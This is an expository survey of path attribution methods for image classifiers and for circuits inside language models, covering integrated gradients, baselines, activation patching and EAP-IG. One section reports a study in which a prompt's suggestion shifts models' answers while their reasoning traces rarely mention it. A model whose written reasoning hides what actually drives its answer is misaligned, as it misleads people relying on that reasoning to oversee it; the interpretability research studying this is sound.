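γ(t) = (1 − t)x₀ + tx + ξ(t), with ξ(0) = ξ(1) = 0

This is always possible, because ξ(t) is the difference between the path and the straight line at time t. The baseline determines the total attribution, f(x) − f(x₀), and the deviation only changes how that total is divided among the pixels.

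Replacing IG from a black image with a flow changes both the baseline and the path, so a better result doesn't show which change helped. The choice of baseline also depends on two things, the pool of possible baselines and the rule that pairs each image with one of them.

The same decomposition shows why exact optimal transport gives straight lines when the cost is squared distance. Let D = x − x₀. The velocity along the path is D + ξ′(t), so its action is

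∫₀¹ ‖D + ξ′(t)‖² dt = ‖D‖² + 2D · ∫₀¹ ξ′(t) dt + ∫₀¹ ‖ξ′(t)‖² dt

The middle term is zero because ξ starts and ends at zero. Any deviation therefore adds to the action, so the path with the least action between two endpoints is a straight line at constant speed. The average action is then smallest when the endpoints are paired to minimize the average ‖D‖². Lines between these pairs don't collide on the way, so one flow can follow all of them. In the earlier example, the squared lengths of the two crossing lines add up to 4, and those of the uncrossed lines add up to 2.

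With an exact flow, the transport method would be ordinary IG from a specially chosen noise image. Zhang and colleagues say the same in their revised version. Any curve in the learned path comes from error in approximating the flow.

The action is also a poor guide to the attributions. Moving along a straight line so that the position at time t is t² instead of t raises the action by a third but leaves every feature's credit unchanged. The lower action of the two-round flows therefore doesn't explain why their maps agreed better.

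Zhang and colleagues added a direct comparison on a subset of CIFAR-10:

| Method | Deletion, black | Deletion, blur | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG from its usual baseline | 0.1825 | 0.3866 | 0.4179 |
| Flow path | 0.1795 | 0.3134 | 0.4303 |
| Straight line from the flow's baseline | 0.1727 | 0.3010 | 0.4286 |

Nearly all of the improvement remains when a straight line replaces the flow path. The straight line is slightly better on both deletion tests and slightly worse on insertion.

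### Removing the generator piece by piece

Kavak and Wachinger repeated this comparison on a much larger scale. They used photographs from ImageNet, a pet dataset and a flower dataset, with two classifiers for each. The generators were a flow model called PixelDiT and a diffusion model whose paths curve more. Five of their nine metrics test faithfulness, three measure whether the credit falls on the marked object, and one measures whether the map changes with the class being explained.

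They removed the parts of the generative method in order. First they straightened the path but kept the endpoints. Then they shuffled the baselines, so that each photograph got the noise image recovered from another. Finally they dropped the generator and drew a baseline from Gaussian noise, clamped to the range of valid pixel values. These are the averages over all six combinations of dataset and classifier:

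| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Similarity between classes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG from black | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.612 |
| Flow path | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.585 |
| Flow, straightened | 0.137 | 0.333 | 0.546 |
| Flow, straightened and shuffled | 0.125 | 0.342 | 0.529 |
| Diffusion path | 0.156 | 0.320 | 0.613 |
| Diffusion, straightened | 0.137 | 0.334 | 0.572 |
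| Diffusion, straightened and shuffled | 0.127 | 0.342 | 0.549 |
| One Gaussian baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.527 |

For each change, they also ran 48 significance tests per generator on matched images, with a correction for the number of tests:

| Change | Better | No difference detected | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightening the flow path | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Straightening the diffusion path | 33 | 12 | 3 |
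| Shuffling the flow's baselines | 16 | 28 | 4 |
| Shuffling the diffusion baselines | 17 | 28 | 3 |
| Replacing the flow method with one Gaussian baseline | 23 | 20 | 5 |
| Replacing the diffusion method with one Gaussian baseline | 40 | 8 | 0 |

Straightening clearly helped the diffusion paths. For the flow model, 13 of the 48 tests favoured the curved path, 10 favoured the straight one and 25 found no difference. This is less one-sided than Kavak and Wachinger suggest when they stress that 35 tests did not favour the curve. On the five faithfulness metrics, the curved path won 11 of 30 tests and the straight one won none. However, six of those wins were on a single metric, which correlates the ranking of pixel groups with their effects, and the differences in deletion and insertion were tiny. The curve may help slightly, but it is hard to justify running a large generator for so small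 a benefit.

More surprisingly, shuffling the recovered noise images among the photographs improved the deletion score in all 12 combinations of dataset, classifier and generator. If each photograph's own noise image were an especially suitable baseline for it, shuffling should have made the attributions worse. One possible explanation is that the recovered noise retains faint traces of its own photograph, which make the two endpoints too similar in some places. The test doesn't rule out a benefit from the exact optimal pairing, since both generators recover only approximate baselines.

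A single Gaussian baseline then did about as well as the shuffled ones, or slightly better. The generators' most useful contribution was apparently to replace a black baseline with a noisy one.

Kavak and Wachinger also found problems in two earlier diffusion methods. DDPath's published algorithm averages the gradients without multiplying them by the step lengths, so for the score f(x) = x it returns 1 whatever the endpoints are. DiffIG steers its paths with a network trained on the difference between insertion and deletion scores, which is also its main test metric. Without the steering, DiffIG kept 96 to 99 per cent of its best result, and averaging over more paths helped much more than steering did.

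### Averaging over noise baselines

The strongest method in the comparison is also simple. Expected Gaussian IG draws M noise images, computes ordinary IG from each of them, and averages the results:

φᵢ = (1/M) Σₘ IGᵢ(x; x₀⁽ᵐ⁾)

The credits sum to the photograph's score minus the average score of the noise images. This can divide the same total very differently from IG with a single baseline. For x₁x₂² at the input (1, 1), IG from (0, 0) gives x₁ a credit of 1/3 and x₂ a credit of 2/3. If the baselines are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, without clamping, the average credit to x₁ is

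∫₀¹ [t² + (1 − t)²] dt = 2/3

and x₂ gets 1/3. The total is still 1, because the average score of the noise is 0. The split reverses because x₂² already averages 1 in the noise, so x₁ has a large effect from the start of the path.

With 16 baselines and 100 steps each, Expected Gaussian IG had a deletion score of 0.090 and an insertion score of 0.458. Kavak and Wachinger compared it with a method that averages 16 paths from one noise baseline, changing the pixels at different random rates on each path. With the same number of gradients, that method scored 0.099 for deletion and 0.417 for insertion. Averaging over baselines did better in 40 of 48 tests and worse in one.

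Expected Gaussian IG ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine metrics and second on the other two. However, it used 16 times as many gradients as the flow methods, so the single-baseline results are a fairer comparison with them. The ranking also excludes three methods that ran only on one of the classifiers, ResNet-50. On that classifier, one of the three, Guided Grad-CAM, beat Expected Gaussian IG on all three object-location metrics when scores were averaged over the two datasets with marked objects.

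The replacement colour in the faithfulness tests gives noise baselines a further advantage over black ones. Kavak and Wachinger replace removed pixels with the average colour of the training images. On their scale from −1 to 1, this is between −0.19 and −0.03 for ImageNet, close to the noise average of 0. If the score were linear, with weight wᵢ on pixel value xᵢ, replacing the pixel with the average value mᵢ would lower the score by wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ). Expected Gaussian IG would assign the pixel wᵢxᵢ on average, which is nearly the same, while IG from black would assign it wᵢ(xᵢ + 1).

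This match can't explain the whole result. Expected Gradients, which uses training images as baselines, also has a suitable average, yet it did worse on all nine metrics, though it used a cruder estimate of the integral. The match also shouldn't affect the comparisons between flow and Gaussian baselines much, because both start from noise.

Even the best method was poor at predicting the effects of removing pixels. One faithfulness metric measures the correlation between the summed credits of random sets of about 5 per cent of the pixel values and the drop in score when each set is removed. Expected Gaussian IG had an average correlation of 0.21, compared with 0.07 for the flow path and 0.02 for IG from black.

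None of the nine metrics measures agreement across seeds, but averaging should improve it. If two maps from single noise baselines have a correlation of r, two averages over M baselines have a correlation of

Mr / [1 + (M − 1)r]

With M = 16, an r of 0.32 would be enough to reach 0.88. Averaging might therefore make the maps about as stable as a second round of flow training does, without any training. But a stable average can still be unfaithful, because averaging removes only random variation, not errors that all the baselines share.

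### Paths through probability distributions

In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) propose a path whose points are probability distributions instead of individual inputs. Their method, Reveal-IG, starts with a broad distribution and narrows it around the input, as if revealing the input bit by bit. At each stage, it explains the classifier's average score over the current distribution.

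For images, every pixel value has a Gaussian distribution with a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ. The means move from 0 to the photograph's pixel values, and the standard deviations fall from 1 to 0.25. If G is the average score, the credit of pixel i is

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ [ (∂G/∂μᵢ) · μᵢ′(t) + (∂G/∂σᵢ) · σᵢ′(t) ] dt

For Gaussian distributions, this description is equivalent to one that evaluates the model at individual points along a path, although Murphy and Shrestha contrast the two. Any sample from the distribution at time t equals μ(t) + σ(t)ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. Holding ε fixed while t runs from 0 to 1 traces an ordinary path from a noise image to a slightly noisy copy of the photograph. The formula above averages the path attributions over all such paths.

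These paths are straight if the means and standard deviations change at constant rates. In that case, Reveal-IG differs from Expected Gaussian IG mainly in the noise that remains at the end. If the final standard deviation were 0, the two methods would be the same apart from the clamping and the scale of the pixel values.

That noise makes a large difference to the results. Murphy and Shrestha ranked pixels by positive credit on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score. They also correlated the summed credits of random sets of pixels with the effect of removing them. The results for a ResNet-50 classifier were:

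| Method | Insertion minus deletion | Correlation with removal effects |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.076 | 0.020 |
| Guided IG | 0.104 | 0.036 |
| Reveal-IG, final deviation 1/256 | 0.124 | 0.035 |
| Reveal-IG, final deviation 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.080 |
| Reveal-IG, final deviation 1 | 0.177 | 0.054 |

With almost no noise at the end, Reveal-IG was only slightly better than Guided IG on the first measure and no better on the second. The settings were compared on the same photographs as the main results, which probably makes the choice of 0.25 look a little better than it is. When the ranking ignored the sign of the credits, Reveal-IG had no clear advantage (0.196 against 0.199) over Blur IG, which uses a path of increasingly sharp images.

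The remaining noise also means that the credits sum to the change in the average score over slightly noisy copies of the photograph, not to the change in the model's score for the photograph itself. For x₁x₂² at (1, 1), the average score with a final standard deviation of 0.25 is 1 + 0.25² = 1.0625, so the credits sum to 1.0625 instead of 1. This average may still be a sensible thing to explain.

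For tables, Reveal-IG uses only feature values that occur in the data. It starts each feature with roughly its overall distribution and gradually shifts the probability towards values close to the applicant's own. This requires no model gradients, so it also works for decision trees. But it draws every feature independently, so it can produce the same impossible combinations as ordinary Shapley calculations.

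Murphy and Shrestha tested this version on bike rentals, house prices and wine quality. It was more stable than IG under small changes to the input on all three, but KernelSHAP, an approximation of Shapley values, better predicted which features raise or lower the output. On the bike data, LIME's explanations were stable but unfaithful. They changed least when the input changed, with a sensitivity of 2.0 compared with 2.5 for Reveal-IG and 4.1 for KernelSHAP. But LIME scored only 0.08 on the test of whether positive credits raise the output and negative ones lower it, compared with 0.97 for Reveal-IG and 1.01 for KernelSHAP.

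Reveal-IG takes about 1.1 seconds per photograph, compared with 0.17 for IG. For the bike data it takes about 1.5 seconds, while IG and KernelSHAP take a few thousandths of a second.

### When the baseline is a counterfactual

The ablations by Kavak and Wachinger use paths from noise to a photograph, so their results may not hold for a path between two classes. But the argument about straight lines applies to any two sufficiently regular distributions. An exact optimal flow from healthy scans to diseased ones would therefore also follow straight lines, and its attributions would equal IG between the matched scans.

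Pairing probably matters much more for counterfactuals than for noise images. Swapping one noise image for another loses little, because both are about equally unlike a given photograph. A good counterfactual shares almost everything with its input, so replacing it with another input's counterfactual introduces unrelated differences. This would explain why other patients' healthy scans were poor baselines in the study by Geiger and colleagues. It also fits the results of COLA, which pairs loan applicants with counterfactuals by the same least-squared-distance rule as optimal transport and never reached its full effect with random pairing.

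Curved paths might also be more useful between counterfactuals. A straight line from noise to a photograph passes through noisy versions of that photograph, whereas a straight line between two scans can produce double edges. A path through a generator's latent space could avoid these. Kavak and Wachinger did not test such paths, but they expect generative models may still be valuable for meaningful counterfactuals. The closest existing test is the wafer-map experiment with IG², where the curved path mainly improved the insertion score.

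The same procedure would work for latent paths. Researchers could decode a path between a scan and its counterfactual, then compare its attributions with those from a straight line between the same two images. If the attributions differ, researchers could replace whole structures in the scan, such as the lung edge, to see which attribution better predicts the classifier's response.

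## Language-model activations between two prompts

A researcher can replace an intermediate result inside a language model exactly, because each one is a list of numbers that can be copied from another run of the model. Replacing one structure in a scan, by comparison, takes careful image editing.

The models are transformers, which split a prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and convert each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. A series of layers then processes the embeddings. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. The heads and blocks add their outputs, or activations, to a running total called the residual stream, which later components read from.

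### Two prompts that differ in one word

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, pair each prompt with a counterfactual, which is a changed version of it. A model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and its counterfactual, "The key on the cabinet", with "is". In another pair, "Tirana, the capital of" becomes "Brasilia, the capital of". The score for each of these two prompts is the logit (the model's raw score for a possible next word) of "Albania" minus the logit of "Brazil". On pairs of capitals, GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, averages 6.12 on the original prompts and −6.72 on the counterfactuals, so the change to explain is 12.84.

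In some pairs, the second prompt only removes the model's preference for an answer. In one task, the first prompt says that Mary and John go to the store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the model should answer "Mary". Replacing the second "John" with a third name reduces the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" from 3.80 to 0.03, so this second prompt is closer to a neutral baseline.

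Activation patching measures how much one component contributes to the difference:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the score.
2. Run it on the second prompt and store all the activations.
3. Run it on the original prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored value and let the later layers recompute.
4. Take the change in score as that component's effect.

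Researchers often patch edges, the connections between components, in the same way. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and each requires its own run for every pair of prompts.

### Estimating a patch from the gradient

Let a be a component's activation on the original prompt and a + δ its activation on the second. Let M be the score as a function of this activation, with the rest of the run on the original prompt. The effect of the patch is then

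M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

Here ∇M is the gradient and H contains the second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, the activation difference times the gradient. One backward pass gives the gradients for all components, so attributing all of them takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

This estimate fails when the score is saturated. Suppose the score is tanh(a), which levels off near 1, and the activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the second. These are the results of several ways to estimate the effect:

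| Method | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Actual patch | −0.995 |
| Slope at 3 (attribution patching) | −0.030 |
| Slope at 3 with the second-order term | −0.118 |
| Slope at 0 | −3.000 |
| Average of the slopes at 0 and 3 | −1.515 |
| Average of the slopes at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3 | −0.697 |

Attribution patching misses 97 per cent of the effect. The last row uses a path, but five steps are too few for an accurate estimate when each slope comes from the end of its step. Taking the slopes at the midpoints would give −0.995.

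*AtP* (2024) identifies two kinds of component that attribution patching wrongly ranks as unimportant. The first is an attention head so focused on one token that small changes have almost no effect. The remedy is to recompute the attention exactly and use gradients only from there on. The second is a component whose positive and negative effects nearly cancel. Randomly dropping some connections during the backward pass breaks up the cancellation.

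### Averaging gradients between the prompts

Edge attribution patching applies the first-order estimate to edges. A component's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so the effect of the edge from u to v is roughly the change in u's output times the gradient at v's input. Hanna and colleagues replaced that single gradient with an average along a path, and called the result edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG):

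score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂(input of v), for k = 1, …, m

The z terms are u's outputs on the two prompts, and L is the negative of the task score. The kth gradient is computed by running the model on the blended embeddings e′ + (k/m)(e − e′), where e is the embeddings of the original prompt and e′ those of the second. The experiments used m = 5 steps, and three steps worked about as well.

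Attribution along the path can also explain how far the model's whole output distribution moves from its original one. This distance is zero on the original prompt and can't be negative, so its gradient there is zero and attribution patching gives every edge a score of zero. The gradient is non-zero at most blended inputs along the path.

To test the method, they selected a set of high-scoring edges, called a circuit, and replaced the activations on all other edges with those from the second prompt. A faithful circuit preserves the original score. On the capitals task, circuits from EAP-IG preserved at least 20 percentage points more of the score difference than circuits from the single gradient. On the keys task, the single-gradient circuits preserved nothing until they had 1,000 edges, because the method had missed the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP block. On the task with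 Mary and John, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 60 per cent, while circuits from actual patching quickly passed 80 per cent.

EAP-IG scores correlated with the actual patching effects at above 0.8 on all six tasks, always more strongly than the single-gradient scores. But the errors were not consistently smaller, and the ranking of all edges agreed less well with actual patching. The improvement was mostly in the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

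### Two methods with one name

Some papers use "EAP-IG" for a method that blends activations instead of embeddings. The difference is visible in a toy model whose embedding is a single number x, which is 0 on the second prompt and 1 on the original. The model has two hidden activations, h₁ = x and h₂ = x², and its score is their product, h₁h₂.

| Method | Credit to h₁ | Credit to h₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
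| Blend the embeddings | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Blend both activations together | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Blend one activation, keep the other at its original value | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Actual patching, one activation at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The score changes by 1, and only the attributions in the second row add up to that. Blending the embeddings gives a total below 1 because the formula multiplies the average gradient by the whole change in h₂, as if h₂ changed at a constant rate. Conductance, described in the first section, uses the actual rate and gives 1/3 and 2/3.

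The third method has to treat components separately, so it needs many more gradients. Hanna and colleagues discuss an intermediate version that blends the activations of one group of parallel components at a time, so the compute it needs grows with the model's depth. In GPT-2 small, the circuits it found were about as faithful as those found by blending embeddings.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat blending inputs and blending activations as separate estimators. They used each to find a circuit for subject–verb agreement in a small Llama model, and 53 per cent of the edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in both. However, each circuit gave a different answer from the full model in about three-quarters of cases, so neither described the model well.

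Researchers who report EAP-IG results should therefore say what they blended. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes blending activations, while the consistency study discussed below blends embeddings.

### What agreement with patching establishes

Attribution patching can be badly wrong about real models too. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained five tiny transformers, each with a different random seed, to track nested brackets, and compared the predicted and measured effects of ten components in each model. The measured effect was the change in loss when a component's average activation replaced its actual one. The correlations between predicted and measured effects were −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59 for attribution patching, and all above 0.9995 for IG. On Pythia-70m, a small general language model, the correlation across its six layers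 was 0.05 for attribution patching and 0.98 for IG.

With ten components, a correlation needs to be about 0.63 in size to differ reliably from zero, so the evidence for a negative relationship is weak. The evidence that the estimates were useless in these models is much stronger. McCann attributes the failure to gradients being small and noisy near the end of training. An average activation is also probably further from the original than one from a nearly identical prompt, which makes a first-order estimate less accurate.

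IG's near-perfect agreement with patching follows from completeness. McCann blended one component at a time, as in the third row of the toy table, so the credits within that component must sum to the effect of replacing it. The agreement shows that 32 steps were enough to compute the integral, and McCann warns against reading it as evidence about the mechanism. When the embeddings are blended instead, the credits don't have to sum to the patching effect, so agreement with patching is an empirical result.

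Errors between matched prompts are often smaller. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimates with actual patching for 14 combinations of model and task. They measured the average error for the five components with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of effects. Their own method adds the second-order term from the expansion above, either once or at each of five steps. Some of the results were:

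| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrections | IG, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |

In the first two rows, taking several steps removes most of the error. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by actual patching but 27th by attribution patching, and a single correction raised it to 12th. In the Pythia model, a single correction made the estimate worse because the two activations were too far apart.

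The last two rows are puzzling. IG here blends one head at a time, so enough steps should bring the error close to zero. But the Pythia error was still 18.8 per cent with about four times as many gradients. The gradient calculation and the reference patches may have measured slightly different interventions.

Even exact agreement would only establish what happens when one component changes and the others keep their original activations. In the toy table, each activation has an effect of 1, but the whole change is also 1. Individual effects can add up to more than the total in real models too. Zhao and colleagues studied why models report high confidence in wrong answers, and their score measured how strongly a model preferred high confidence numbers to low ones. In one Qwen model, the individual effects of the ten top-ranked components summed to 20.3, although the whole score was only about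 10. Patching all ten together lowered the score by 8.5. In a Llama model, several top-ranked MLP blocks had no effect when patched alone.

Exact patching does not always find the best circuit. In *IPE*, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) compared circuits from exact edge patching with circuits from EAP-IG with blended activations. The two were almost equally close to GPT-2's behaviour on the names task, with distances of 0.02 and 0.03 (0 is best). For Qwen2.5, the distances were 0.49 for exact patching and 0.01 for EAP-IG. Effects measured one edge at a time may be a poor guide to which edges work together, so a circuit also needs to be tested as a whole.

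### Consistent circuits that are not specific

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether circuits recur across examples of a task (consistency) and differ between tasks (specificity). They used six tasks, from two-digit addition to school science questions, and five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompt pairs per task, they kept the 10 per cent of units with the largest EAP-IG scores. They defined the task's circuit as the units kept for at least half of the pairs.

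Specificity was measured by setting a circuit's activations to zero and recording the loss of accuracy. The specificity gap is a task's loss of accuracy when its own circuit is removed minus its average loss when another task's circuit is removed.

| Units | Typical share of an example's circuit found in the task circuit | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
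| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of whole components were very consistent, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing its own. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more task-specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

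Setting an activation to zero also removes information shared by both prompts in a pair, which EAP-IG is not designed to detect. This could make the component circuits look less specific than they are. Li and Subramani repeated the test with average activations from the changed prompts, which should keep more of the shared information, but the gap was still only 1.6 points.

The study also used relevance patching, which changes how gradients pass through the network. The choice of attribution method affected the circuits more than the task did. For the same task, component circuits from EAP-IG and relevance patching had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. High consistency across examples can therefore partly reflect which components a method tends to select.

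Some of the variation between examples comes from real differences in edges' effects. Méloux and colleagues measured these effects in GPT-2 small and found that an edge's standard deviation across prompt pairs was often about half its mean. The standard deviation of the edge attribution patching estimates often exceeded their mean, so the approximation added noise. When they repeatedly resampled the prompts and reran the circuit search with EAP-IG, the average overlap between two circuits was 0.56.

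### Why the second prompt matters

A component with the same activation on both prompts gets zero attribution, just as an unchanged entry on a loan form does. Neither attribution nor patching will therefore identify a component that handles the words "on the cabinet" the same way in both sentences about keys.

The second prompt also determines which part of a task the comparison isolates. Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name, so no name appears twice. Li and Subramani use a similar task but change which of the two names appears twice. A component that only detects that some name is repeated should activate differently across Hanna and colleagues' two prompts but similarly across Li and Subramani's. It could therefore be important in one circuit and absent from the other, even with the same model and original sentence.

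The size of the change between prompts also matters: when Méloux and colleagues created second prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings, the circuits they found changed with the amount of noise. A result from one kind of pair is therefore evidence about that contrast, and testing it on other kinds would show how far it generalises.

In November 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, proposed finding circuits without a second prompt. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, rewrites each prompt in several ways that keep its meaning. It then has three stages:

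1. Compute the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights, and average it over the versions of each prompt.
2. For the attention heads or the MLP weights of each layer, use singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which these gradients lie, keeping enough to cover 95 per cent of their squared size.
3. Score each unit by its share in those directions, adjusted for its number of weights, times how well the gradients of different prompts agree.

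On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the rankings performed about as well as or better than those from the EAP methods. The ten highest-ranked heads on the names task all belonged to the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand.

This method is an alternative to path attribution, since it has no endpoints and no score difference to divide. It keeps some of the contrast, because the task score can compare a right answer with a wrong one, and the evaluation replaces activations with those from a changed prompt.

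The third stage can hide differences in gradient size. Suppose a layer has two units with one weight each, and two prompts have the gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1). The first direction covers 90 per cent of the squared size, so the 95 per cent rule keeps both. Both units then get the same share, although the first unit's gradient is three times as large. Rewording the prompt also doesn't solve saturation, because a saturated head can have a small gradient for every version.

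### Tracing a suggestion through a reasoning trace

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This makes it harder to compare two prompts, because the model may write different text each time. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, avoid this problem by running the model on the same response after each prompt and comparing its next-token predictions at every position.

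Their October study gave two models stories about ethical conflicts and asked whether the author was in the wrong. One prompt in each pair also suggested that the author was in the wrong. This suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2 to 72.6 per cent for Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3 to 62.5 per cent for a DeepSeek model. The researchers found explicit mentions of the suggestion in only 4 of 500 Gemma responses and 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses. Reading the reasoning would therefore often not reveal the suggestion's influence.

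The suggestion makes one prompt longer than the other, so their activations don't line up token by token. Instead of copying activations, the researchers trained a small network, the edit module, that adds a correction zⱼ to the residual stream at each token j, about halfway through the model. Training makes the model's predictions under one prompt as close as possible to its predictions under the other. Let ℓ(z) be the remaining distance between the two sets of predictions. The attribution then explains the reduction

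U(z) = ℓ(0) − ℓ(z)

The baseline is no edit, and all the edits strengthen together along the path αz as α goes from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients (IG) with 16 steps divides the reduction among the tokens.

To test the attributions, Im and colleagues removed one edit at a time, left the others in place and measured how far the predictions moved away from the target. They did this for ten edits per response, and computed the rank correlation between attribution and effect within each response. The medians were:

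| Model | Attribution | Size of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek | 0.68 | 0.53 |

The attributions predicted the effects better than edit size did, especially for Gemma. But five of the ten edits were chosen because they had the largest attributions, and the other five were chosen at random. This selection guarantees a wide range of attributions but not of edit sizes, so it probably favours attribution. Repeating the comparison with ten random edits, or with the five largest edits and five random ones, would be fairer.

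Removing an edit also tests only the edit module's solution, which may differ from how the model normally processes the suggestion. For DeepSeek, the edits recovered 47.8 per cent of the difference between the two sets of predictions, so the attributions leave more than half of it unexplained. A module trained to reproduce the other prompt's activations recovered only 20.4 per cent.

The attributions were most useful for suggesting where to look. Many of the largest were on the question and on tokens with little meaning. In Gemma's responses, 29.5 per cent of the four-space indents ranked in the top 5 per cent of tokens by attribution.

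The researchers then used the unedited models and patched in activations from the other prompt at the question and at these filler tokens. This moved the predictions towards those for the other prompt, and could change how the model framed a story and sometimes its final answer. In one example, removing the suggestion's influence made Gemma more likely to say that the author felt "guilt" than that the author was "suspicious". This second experiment is better evidence than the correlations because it uses activations that the model itself produced.

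### Changing the coordinates

Apollo Research's short post *Interpretability* argues that IG is especially suitable for internal activations. A loan application has natural features, such as income and debt, but a point in the residual stream is a vector that can be described with any set of perpendicular axes. The post therefore adds a requirement to the usual axioms. If one axis points exactly along the vector from the baseline to the activation, that axis should get all the credit and the others none. IG, which follows a straight line from the baseline, is the only path attribution method that always satisfies this.

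The toy score x₁x₂² from the first section shows why. Here x₁ and x₂ are activations that go from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives a coordinate u along the diagonal and a coordinate v across it. On the straight line, v is always 0, so u gets all the credit. If x₁ moves first, v rises to 0.71 and returns to 0, and it gets a credit of 1/3 even though it is 0 at both ends.

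McCann provides evidence that the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. The internal coordinates of nine copies of Pythia-70m, trained from different seeds, differed by what looked like random rotations. A tool trained to reconstruct the activations of one copy did worse on another than guessing the average activation. After a single rotation, it worked nearly as well as on the original copy.

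The argument is weaker for the neurons inside an MLP block, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes those axes special. Even in the residual stream, a single axis's credit depends on the analyst's choice of axes. The straight line gives credits of 1/3 and 2/3 with the original axes, and 1 and 0 with the rotated ones. It keeps these two sets of credits consistent with each other but doesn't show which axes are meaningful.

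Apollo Research also leaves the choice of baseline open. Zero is arbitrary, and with average activations, computing a layer from the previous layer's average usually doesn't give that layer's own average. Activations from a second prompt avoid this problem because they all come from the same run.

### States between two prompts

A point halfway between two real prompts may be unlike anything the model normally processes. For example, no token has an embedding that is the average of those for "key" and "keys". Activations can also change sharply between two prompts, so an activation halfway between them may never occur in normal use, and the gradient there may be weak evidence of how the model handles either prompt.

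Choosing natural prompts helps only at the ends of the path. Zhao and colleagues replaced a model's earlier wrong answer with the true one, and avoided random tokens because these might cause unusual activations. But activations blended between the two prompts can still be unusual. Actual patching has a milder version of this problem, since it puts one activation from the second prompt among activations from the first.

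One simple alternative averages the gradients at the two real prompts and uses no blended inputs. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG clearly beat it on only one of their six tasks, subject–verb agreement, so on the other five the blended inputs seem to have added little beyond the gradient at the second prompt. The two-ended average can still be inaccurate. In the tanh example, it overestimates the effect by about half. When the two methods disagree strongly about a component, patching it directly takes only one extra run per pair of prompts.

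## What a path attribution does not tell about the model near an input

Like activation patching, which replaces a component completely, a path attribution explains a complete change from one input to another. Its credits don't show how the score would respond to smaller changes, although people often read them that way. Even when the credits are exact, a large positive credit for income doesn't mean that a little more income would raise the applicant's score further.

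### Two models with the same credit

Suppose two models each have a single feature x, which goes from 0 to 1 along the path. One has the score f(x) = x and the other g(x) = 3x − 2x². Both scores go from 0 to 1, so by completeness x gets a credit of 1 in each. But at x = 1 the slope of f is 1, while the slope of g, which is 3 − 4x, is −1, so a small further increase in x raises the first score and lowers the second.

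No other complete method could distinguish these models. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves this for larger models too. If a model uses only one of its features, and a complete method gives unused features no credit, the used feature's credit must equal the whole score difference.

The separate step contributions do show a difference:

| Segment | f(x) = x | g(x) = 3x − 2x² |
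|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | +0.10 | +0.28 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | +0.10 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| 0.9 to 1 | +0.10 | −0.08 |
| All ten segments | +1.00 | +1.00 |

The second score peaks at 1.125 when x is 0.75 and then falls. Summing the steps hides the fall behind the earlier gains.

Even the contributions of separate steps describe the model only along the path taken. A third model, whose score is x up to 1 and 2 − x after that, has the same step contributions as f, but its score falls as soon as x exceeds 1. A ReLU network can compute this score exactly.

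With several features, models that agree along the path can also differ beside it. For example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂ + 10(x₁ − x₂)² are equal on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The extra term and its slopes are zero there, so IG gives both models the same contributions at every step. But lowering x₁ to 0.5 at (1, 1) reduces the first model's score from 2 to 1.5 and raises the second's from 2 to 4.

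### The impossibility theorems

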